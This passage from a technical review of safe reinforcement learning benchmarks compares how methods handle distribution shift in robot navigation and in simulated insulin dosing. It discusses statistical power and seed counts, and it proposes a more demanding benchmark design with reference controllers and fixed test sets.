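where α sets the strength of the shift. One of their tasks is a grid world of 9 by 9 squares with 25 obstacles and an α of 0.5. By this formula, about a fifth of training goals would fall on the outermost ring of squares, compared with about three-fifths of test goals. That is a substantial shift, but the policy still gets some practice with goals at the edge. Moeini and colleagues prove that the overlap between training and testing disappears as α grows without limit, which says little about a value of 0.5.

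Two other tasks use the Point and Car robots without lidar, so the robot detects a hazard only when it touches it and the goal only when it arrives. SCARED, Moeini and colleagues' method, trains by trial and error on many layouts and penalises episodes that go over budget. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a filter called Q-Barrier, which makes an action less likely if its predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget. Safe AD learns by imitation from recordings of another agent adapting to a task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* compares it with CDT, one of the imitation methods from the offline benchmark. The budgets ranged from 10 to 50 per episode.

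| Method | Average cost, Point | Average cost, Car | Episodes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCARED | 4.0 | 2.95 | From the third (Point) or second (Car) |
| SCARED with Q-Barrier | 2.99 | 2.37 | From the third (Point) or second (Car) |
| Safe AD | 10.04 | 14.77 | All |
| CDT | 16.98 | 20.97 | All |

SCARED's costs are not directly comparable with Safe AD's, because the two studies differ in their training methods and in which episodes they count.

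Q-Barrier's advantage on these two tasks depends on leaving out the first episodes, when its costs were higher than those of SCARED alone. A robot that can't sense hazards is most likely to hit them when it first arrives, so a safety comparison should include those episodes. In a separate test over a range of budgets, which averaged cost over the whole adaptation period, Q-Barrier lowered the average by only 2.1% for Point and 1.0% for Car. In the grid world, the filter helped from the start. It cut the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised the average return from 0.62 to 0.90.

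Safe AD and CDT had average costs well below the average budget of 30, but they often went over budget in individual episodes. Safe AD did so in 13.9% of Point episodes and 20.7% of Car episodes, and CDT in 19.5% and 27.0%. When Safe AD went over, it was by about 30 on average. A-Lag, which adds a penalty that it adjusts after each test episode, reduced the share of Car episodes that went over budget to 16.4% but left the share for Point almost unchanged at 13.7%. It also reached slightly fewer goals.

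It is unclear how much of this cost comes from the shift. A robot without lidar would hit some hazards in centre-weighted layouts too, and the main results cover only edge-weighted ones. As a rough comparison, the controllers that produced Safe AD's training recordings went over budget in about 19% of Point episodes and 23% of Car episodes on the training layouts, slightly more often than Safe AD did on the test layouts. But those controllers were designed to explore more when they had more budget, so their violation rate does not show how Safe AD would have done without the shift.

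Variety in the training data mattered here, as it had in MetaDrive. When the recordings covered many budgets instead of one, Safe AD and A-Lag reached the goal nearly twice as often on the shifted Point and Car layouts. The effect on safety was mixed. With the Point robot, costs rose for both methods. With the Car robot, they rose for Safe AD and fell for A-Lag.

The same line of research includes velocity tasks with held-out speed limits. Moeini and colleagues consider these easier than the layout tasks because the test limits come from the same range as the training limits. Q-Barrier cut SCARED's average cost from 1.34 to 0.34 for Ant and from 1.84 to 0.35 for HalfCheetah. Reward rose by 31% for Ant but fell by 39% for HalfCheetah, so the filter's effect on reward varied widely even without a shift in the range of speed limits.

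### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured more directly how a shift affects safety. They trained each policy to recommend insulin doses and meals for one simulated patient with diabetes, then tested it on others, who absorb insulin at different rates and respond to it differently. The policy receives glucose readings and a record of recent insulin and meals, but no direct information about these differences.

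The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The second is a risk index, the average over time of

risk = 10 · f(G)², where f(G) = 1.509 · ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

and G is the glucose level. The risk is about 7.8 at either end of the target range and rises to 13.6 at 60 mg/dL.

The last column of the table shows how many points a safety filter added to time in range, averaged over three groups: people with type 1 diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes who use an insulin pump, and people with type 2 diabetes who don't.

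| Method | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk, training patient | Risk, unseen patients | Gain from filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 | +2.6 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 | +4.0 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 | +7.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 | +8.9 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 | +9.2 |
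| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 | +6.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 | +3.5 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 | +1.6 |

PCPO performed badly on all patients. The other seven methods all met the study's example targets on the training patient (a time in range above 80% and a risk below 5) but missed both on unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, whereas the gap between the best and worst of them on the training patient was less than 7 points. Changing the patient therefore affected time in range more than the choice among these seven methods did.

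The gap is large partly because the test was severe. Kwon and colleagues chose a single training patient because data on real patients are scarce, but a policy trained on one patient cannot learn how patients differ. The training patient may also have been easier to treat than the others. Training a separate policy on each of the other patients would show how much better a policy could do for them. Episode length may also have contributed, since test episodes lasted seven simulated days and training episodes only one.

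The filter uses a learned model to predict how glucose would change after each likely recommendation, and makes the ones that would take it out of the safe range less likely. Across the seven methods that had learned the task, the filter added about 6 points of time in range on average, compared with an average loss of about 10. The share it restored is approximate, because the unfiltered scores in the filter experiments differ from those in the main comparison by up to 3 points. With the filter, PPO-Lagrangian and CRPO met both targets in all three groups.

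The gains were uneven. PPO-Lagrangian gained 14 points in the type 2 group with pumps but only 4.5 in the group without them, where glucose levels also fluctuated more than before. A simpler filter with fixed rules often did more harm than good. Its large insulin corrections could push glucose too low, which triggered extra food and sent glucose up again.

### Changed dynamics and more obstacles

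The unseen patients differ from the training patient in their dynamics, so the same action has a different effect. Worn brakes or a heavy load would similarly change how a robot responds to an action. The usual tests in the three navigation suites keep the dynamics fixed, but robustness researchers were already working on the problem of changed dynamics.

One established approach, domain randomisation, varies settings such as friction during training and maximises average performance. It requires a simulator that allows those settings to be changed, and it offers no guarantee for the worst cases. Another approach trains against the worst case directly, which is difficult to compute. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) proposes a method that needs data from only one training environment. When estimating future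 reward and cost, the method gives more weight to the worse of each action's plausible outcomes.

Suppose braking late has a predicted cost of 0 under nine plausible models of the car and 50 under a tenth. The average over all ten models is 5, but the average over the worst fifth is 25, so training on the second figure favours early braking more strongly. Queeney and Benosman tested their method on simulated control tasks outside the three suites and report robust performance and safety across a range of altered test environments.

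A hand-designed safety rule can make a policy less sensitive to the number of obstacles. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, trained a team of three robots among three obstacles, then tested the policies with up to 21 robots or obstacles. Safety remained almost perfect. A learned policy chooses nearby targets for each robot, while a separate controller keeps the robot at least this far from its nearest neighbours:

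r + d₀ + v²/(2a)

Here r is the basic safety distance, d₀ an extra margin, v the speed at which the two approach each other, and a the available deceleration. The rule works the same way for three obstacles as for 21.

Adding obstacles doesn't change the distance a robot needs to stop, but worn brakes do. At an approach speed of 2 metres per second, a controller that assumes a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared allows 0.5 metres for stopping. If worn brakes provide only half that deceleration, the robot needs 1 metre. Success with more obstacles is therefore weak evidence that the same robot would stay safe if its dynamics changed.

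### Do rankings change under a shift?

There is too little evidence to say. In the diabetes study, the ranking by time in range barely changed on unseen patients. CPO overtook FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian overtook RCPO, while the other four methods kept their places. The ranking by risk changed more, with FOCOPS falling from second to fifth and CPO rising from fourth to first. But apart from PCPO, the methods' times in range on unseen patients were all within 4 points of one another, and most had standard deviations of more than 2 points, so chance could explain much of the reordering.

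The filter changed the ranking more than the new patients did. Without the filter, CUP had the highest time in range on both the training patient and the unseen ones. With it, CUP averaged 79.3% over the three groups, 7.5 points behind CPO and ahead of only TRPO-Lagrangian and PCPO. The filter can only adjust the actions a policy outputs, so the policy that performs best alone may not perform best with a filter.

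Navigation benchmarks offer even less evidence. PPO-Lagrangian overtook PPO in RVN-Bench's unseen scenes, but the margin was small and could be due to chance. The experiments with edge-weighted layouts compare methods after the shift but don't give comparable scores for the same policies before it. To find out whether Safety-Gymnasium's rankings stay the same after a shift, researchers would have to test the same trained policies on standard and shifted layouts, with enough seeds to distinguish a real change in ranking from noise.

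## What would a more demanding benchmark need?

Most of the weaknesses described so far have a known remedy. Researchers have already built many of the parts a more demanding benchmark would need, but they have rarely combined them.

### Reference controllers at both ends

Designers should publish results for at least three reference controllers, because in one comparison on PointGoal1, a motionless robot would have beaten the only policy within budget. The first controller does nothing, and the second is a simple planner with the same sensors as the trained policies. The third has information that no real robot would have, such as the future path of every obstacle, and gives a rough estimate of the best possible performance. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether a collision rate of 10% means that a method is weak or that obstacles trap the robot in a tenth of the layouts.

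Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison in *safe-control-gym*, plotting trained policies and classical controllers on the same axes. Their problems were smaller: balancing a pole on a cart and flying a drone in one or two dimensions. PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match a model-based controller that had not yet learned anything. That controller started with a physical model, so the comparison shows how much even a badly wrong model helps.

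The benchmark should also test each policy with and without the same safety filter. Otherwise, safe behaviour that comes from the filter would improve the policy's score. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) makes this comparison for robots playing a touchdown game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends. However, adding a filter only after training may understate what a method can do, because the policy has not learned to act with it.

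### States in which braking is not enough

When Oh and colleagues removed every violation from Goal and Circle, their filter relied on a stationary car being safe. Level 2 of Safety-Gymnasium's FormulaOne track is more demanding in one respect, because it has barricades inside the racing line that the car can't turn sharply enough to avoid at the last moment (*Seeing Before Colliding*, 2026). But nothing on the track moves, so a stationary car is still safe.

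Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, closed off this escape with "ghosts", hazards that move slowly towards the robot. Compared with eight static hazards, eight ghosts raised the cost of unconstrained TRPO for every type of robot. They also widened the gap in cost between TRPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-IPO, which uses a penalty that grows steeply near the cost limit. Zhao and colleagues conclude that harder constraints separate methods better, though one pair of methods on one task is weak evidence.

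They also report that most methods behaved more safely among ghosts, but this may be an effect of dividing each method's cost by TRPO's. If TRPO's cost rises from 50 to 100 when ghosts replace static hazards, and another method's cost stays at 20, that method's score falls from 0.4 to 0.2 even though it is no safer. A benchmark should also report raw costs.

Unstable machines also make inactivity dangerous. In safe-control-gym, the pole falls if the cart does nothing, and the drone drops if its motors stop.

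Designers can check whether braking is enough to keep a robot safe in a new task. They can take random moments from the episodes of trained policies, make the robot brake fully from each one, and count how often a violation follows within ten seconds. If violations almost never follow, a filter that brakes will probably solve the safety part of the task. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) has a related tool for robots that must learn without anyone resetting them. It includes an exact test of whether the robot can still recover, because learned detectors confuse a robot that is permanently stuck with one that is standing still.

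### Task completion before cost

Picking the highest reward within a cost budget can still select a policy that does almost nothing. On the hardest level of CRAX's six-legged task, the winning method had a reward of 0.1. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum completion rate and comparing costs only among methods that reach it. The simple planner's completion rate is a natural minimum, since an engineer has little reason to use a trained policy that completes fewer tasks.

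The minimum should apply to a method's average over all its training seeds. If researchers dropped the seeds that fell below it, they would judge a method that learns the task in three runs out of ten by those three runs alone.

Some newer work already ties safety to the task in this way. *OmniPiano* (2026) measures whether simulated robot hands respect physical limits while still playing the music.

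### Using obstacles to set the difficulty

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how the number of obstacles changes what a benchmark can detect. A robot crosses a 12-metre square among moving discs with a radius of 40 centimetres. The discs travel at up to 1.5 metres per second, the robot's top speed, and may swerve suddenly. Wang and colleagues trained policies with 20 obstacles, then tested them with 30, and separately with 20 larger ones. Each entry below is the percentage of 500 episodes in which the robot reached its goal.

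| Method | 20 obstacles | 30 obstacles | 20 obstacles, radius 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller with a risk limit | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| The same, with a safety filter added | 65.0% | 48.2% | 58.2% |
| DiffCVaR, policy and safety layer trained together | 97.0% | 88.2% | 95.2% |

Nearly all the failures were collisions. With 20 obstacles, DiffCVaR fails so rarely that a better method could show little improvement. With 30, it fails about four times as often, while the hand-written controller still succeeds in 40% of episodes. The denser setting is therefore better for comparing strong methods, but it does not separate weak ones any better. Wang and colleagues write that plain reinforcement learning often did worse than hand-written control in the harder tests, but it scored about 2 points higher in both settings, a gap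 that chance could easily explain.

Adding obstacles hurt every method more than enlarging them did, although both changes covered about the same share of the floor (10.5% and 10.9%, up from 7%). A rough formula for how often obstacles cross the robot's path suggests why:

encounters per second ≈ (n / A) · v · 2(r + R)

Here n is the number of obstacles, A the floor area, v the typical relative speed, r the obstacles' radius and R the robot's radius. Going from 20 obstacles to 30 raises the encounter rate by 50%, while increasing r from 40 to 50 centimetres raises it by less than 25%. For moving obstacles, the encounter rate is a better guide to difficulty than the share of the floor they cover.

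Designers also need to check that higher levels are harder. In CRAX's Goal task, unconstrained PPO's reward fell from 36.6 at level 1 to 30.0 at level 2, but FOCOPS's rose from 37.2 to 73.3. One solution is to define levels by the simple planner's results, for example the densities at which it succeeds in 80%, 55% and 30% of episodes. Because the planner isn't one of the methods being compared, this also stops designers from choosing densities that favour a particular method.

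### How many test episodes?

Fifty independent episodes without a violation leave a 95% upper limit of about 6% on the violation rate, so they can't rule out a robot that hits something on one trip in twenty. A thousand such episodes would lower the limit to 0.3%.

Comparing two methods takes more episodes. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

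n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A doubling of the failure rate is much easier to detect when failures are common. It takes about 2,300 episodes per method to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% one, but only about 200 to tell 10% from 20%.

This gives designers a statistical reason to make tasks harder. If a new method halved DiffCVaR's failure rate, showing this would take about 1,500 episodes per method with 20 obstacles and 360 with 30. A hard test can't show that a robot is safe enough to use, though. That still takes thousands of episodes under the conditions the robot would face.

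Rare failures also limit what tail measures can add. If no more than a tenth of episodes have any cost, all of the cost falls in the worst tenth. The average over that tenth is ten times the overall average, so it adds no information. To add information, the tail has to be a smaller share of episodes than the violation rate, such as the worst 1%, and estimating it takes a large sample. Fitting a curve to a few extreme episodes is a poor substitute for a large sample. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) call tail fitting fragile in *SteinGate* and propose a different statistical check.

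### Why more episodes can't replace more seeds

The calculation for two methods assumes that episodes are independent samples of what a method produces. Episodes from one training seed all test the same policy. Ten thousand of them would measure that policy's violation rate precisely, but they contain no information about the policy another seed would produce.

With S seeds and m test episodes for each, the standard error of a method's average violation rate is roughly

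√( σ²/S + p(1 − p)/(S·m) )

where p is the average rate and σ is the standard deviation of the true rates from one seed to the next. More episodes shrink only the second term. The table divides 2,300 episodes in different ways, assuming an average rate of 2% and a σ of 2 percentage points.

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 460 | 0.94 points |
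| 10 | 230 | 0.70 points |
| 20 | 115 | 0.53 points |

With five seeds, even unlimited testing would only reduce the error to 0.89 points. If σ were 1 point for both methods, telling a 1% method from a 2% method would take about 18 seeds per method, with 1,000 episodes per seed.

Test scenes cause a similar problem. RVN-Bench has 1,000 fixed test episodes, 20 in each of 50 indoor scenes. A robot that misjudges a glass table in one scene may hit it in several episodes. If the correlation between outcomes in the same scene were 0.1, the 1,000 episodes would be equivalent to about 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or 345, independent ones.

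### Test sets fixed in advance

Researchers should publish the test layouts before anyone trains on the benchmark, and use a program to check that none of them appears in training. Tetteh and Fleming found that all 50 of their MetaDrive test roads were in the training pool, even though the roads' numbers looked new. Researchers also need a third set of layouts for choosing settings, because tuning on the test set is indirectly training on it. In RVN-Bench, Lee and colleagues reserve 50 scenes for this, separate from the 50 for the final test.

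The benchmark should also include several kinds of shift, because success on one may not carry over to another. Yuan and colleagues trained one cart-pole policy against an opponent that disturbed the cart's motor. The policy performed well under random motor noise but less well with a pole of a different length. They could repeat the same disturbances for every controller, which allows fair comparisons between controllers.

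Two other papers offer examples of further shifts that a benchmark could include. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) adapts the Ant and HalfCheetah velocity tasks to robots that suffer damage. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds tests on a highway, an intersection and a racetrack to its main motorway-merging task. Its safety method reduced collisions in all three added tests, though by different amounts.

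### Matched sensors and equal tuning

A benchmark should offer the same layouts with numerical and camera input, as CRAX does. CRAX also lets the policy receive different inputs from the networks that estimate future reward and cost. A researcher could give the policy only images while the other networks get exact positions during training. If the policy then performs as well as one trained on numerical input, the difficulty lies more in learning from images than in acting on them.

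To compare methods fairly, a benchmark needs to tune each one separately, including the settings it shares with other methods, and give every method the same number of attempts. Zhao and colleagues built all of GUARD's methods on TRPO, with identical networks and shared settings, and tuned only the settings specific to each method. This removes many differences unrelated to safety, but the same setting can help one method and hurt another. In Tomilin and colleagues' sweeps on CRAX's Push task, raising the setting that encourages random exploration from 0.005 to 0.02 increased PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 70 and cut FOCOPS's from 50 to 29.

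Network design also affects the results. With 20 obstacles, DiffCVaR leads plain reinforcement learning by 39 points. When Wang and colleagues removed the safety layer but kept the network, which represents the robot and obstacles as a graph, the method still succeeded in 80.4% of episodes. More than half of the lead may therefore come from the network rather than from how the method handles safety.

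The same number of attempts can take different amounts of computing time. On CRAX's robot arm task, a 500-million-step run took 13 minutes with PPO and 41 minutes with SAC. Researchers should fix the number of attempts and also report the computing hours.

### An example benchmark

The following design meets these requirements with one task, based on Wang and colleagues' crowd.

| Part | Choice |
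|---|---|
| Task | Cross a hall 12 metres square to a goal within 60 seconds, at 20 steps per second |
| Robot | Two wheels, top speed 1.5 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² |
| Obstacles in training | 20 moving discs that sometimes swerve |
| Sensors | Distances and relative speeds in one version, the last three camera images in the other |
| Cost | Squared impact speed at the first collision, which ends the episode |
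| Cost budget | 0.1, equal to one collision at 1 m/s in every ten episodes |
| Reference controllers | Parked robot, simple planner, planner that knows all future paths |
| Test sets | 1,000 layouts each: standard, 30 obstacles, brakes at half strength, hall with narrow doorways |
| Tuning | 20 settings per method, three seeds each, on separate layouts |
| Final training | 12 new seeds per method |
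| Minimum completion | The simple planner's rate on the standard layouts |

At top speed the robot needs 1.1 metres to stop, or 2.25 metres with weak brakes, and an obstacle can still hit it after it stops. The cost is the squared impact speed because collision energy grows with the square of the speed. A crash therefore has a higher cost than a gentle bump, whereas a simple count of collisions would treat them the same.

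Wagner and colleagues found that safety probability on PointGoal2 varied by up to 8 points. If collision rates vary that much between policies trained from different seeds, twelve seeds give about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

The reporting table would have one row per method for each test set. The numbers below are invented to show how to read it.

| Controller | Goals reached | Episodes with a collision | Average cost | Average cost, worst 1% |
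|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked robot | 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Simple planner | 55% | 44% | 0.88 | 7.5 |
| Planner that knows all future paths | 98% | 1% | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Method A | 86% | 5% | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| Method B | 84% | 10% | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Method C | 31% | 3% | 0.03 | 1.8 |

Method C has the lowest cost of the three trained methods but reaches fewer goals than the simple planner, so it is left out of the safety comparison. Methods A and B have the same average cost. A collides half as often as B, but its worst collisions are more violent, so a designer has to decide whether frequency or severity matters more. A real table would also give a 95% interval for each entry. Twelve seeds would reliably detect the 5-point gap between A and B only if policies varied by no more than about 4 points.

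Suppose researchers compare six methods. Tuning takes 6 × 20 × 3 = 360 training runs, and final training takes another 72. All 432 runs would take about four days on one graphics processor at 13 minutes each, the time Tomilin and colleagues measured for a PPO run. They would take about eight days if the moving crowd halved the speed, and 125 days at Safety-Gymnasium's highest measured speed of 20,000 steps per second.

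Camera input would require more computing time. If images made each run ten times slower, the camera version would take 39 days on one processor, or about five days on eight.

Testing takes little compute by comparison. Running all 72 final policies on all four test sets takes 288,000 episodes, or at most 346 million steps, which is fewer than in a single training run. Once a fast simulator exists, there is therefore little reason to test a policy on only 50 episodes.

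### How existing benchmarks compare

None of the five suites in this table meets every requirement.

| | HASARD | CRAX | RVN-Bench | GUARD | safe-control-gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference for difficulty | Human player | Unconstrained PPO | Trained methods only | Unconstrained TRPO | Classical controllers |
| Standing still can be unsafe | On moving platforms | If a walking robot falls | No | Yes, with ghosts | Yes |
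| Minimum task completion | No | No | No | No | No |
| Main measure of harm | Average cost | Average cost | Collisions per km | Average cost and cost rate | Share of time in violation |
| Held-out or shifted tests | No | No | Held-out scenes | No | Changed pole length, added noise |
| Input | Camera | Numbers or camera | Camera, with optional depth | Numbers | Numbers |
| Effort per method | Equal steps | Equal steps, shared settings | Unequal hardware | Shared settings, some tuning | Tuning left open |

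Different suites have different strengths. safe-control-gym has the best reference controllers, but its tasks don't involve navigating among obstacles. RVN-Bench separates training and test scenes most clearly, but its scenes are static. CRAX is fast and supports both kinds of input, so it would probably be the easiest to extend with moving obstacles and fixed test sets.

Several suites from 2026 extend safety testing beyond navigation. *OopsieVerse* (2026) simulates damage during robot manipulation, which is closer to harm than the number of steps an agent spends in a marked hazard zone. *MANIGUARD* (2026) evaluates manipulation against explicit safety specifications. Both broaden the range of dangers researchers can study, but a manipulation benchmark can't replace one for robots that move through crowds.

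### Realism, speed and difficulty

Realistic simulation limits how many times researchers can repeat an experiment. With detailed physics, a single copy of safe-control-gym runs 10 to 20 times faster than real time. At the higher speed, one 500-million-step run of the example task would take two weeks, and 432 runs one after another would take 17 years. CRAX avoids this delay, but its physics engine does not yet support every type of collision.

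A benchmark's realism in one respect can also make its gaps elsewhere easy to miss. RVN-Bench's images come from scans of real buildings, but its robot has no momentum, so a policy could do well there and still brake too late on a real robot.

Yuan and colleagues cite an older rule from control engineering that a benchmark should be complex enough to expose problems in a controller but simple enough for clear comparisons. A task that combined cameras, crowds, weak brakes and narrow doorways might be realistic, but if every method failed, nobody could tell which part caused the failure. Testing each change separately, as in the example, avoids this problem.

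Stricter budgets can push methods towards the same low reward. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with different budgets and found that lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. A budget near zero may be right for a dangerous machine, but on a hard task it could leave only inactive policies to compare.

A task's difficulty also depends on what training the benchmark allows. In CRAX, training on easier levels first improved results on the hardest level of the humanoid height task and the two-legged robot's hazard path, but not on Goal. A benchmark that allows training only on its hardest level might therefore make a task look impossible when the methods could solve it after training on easier levels.
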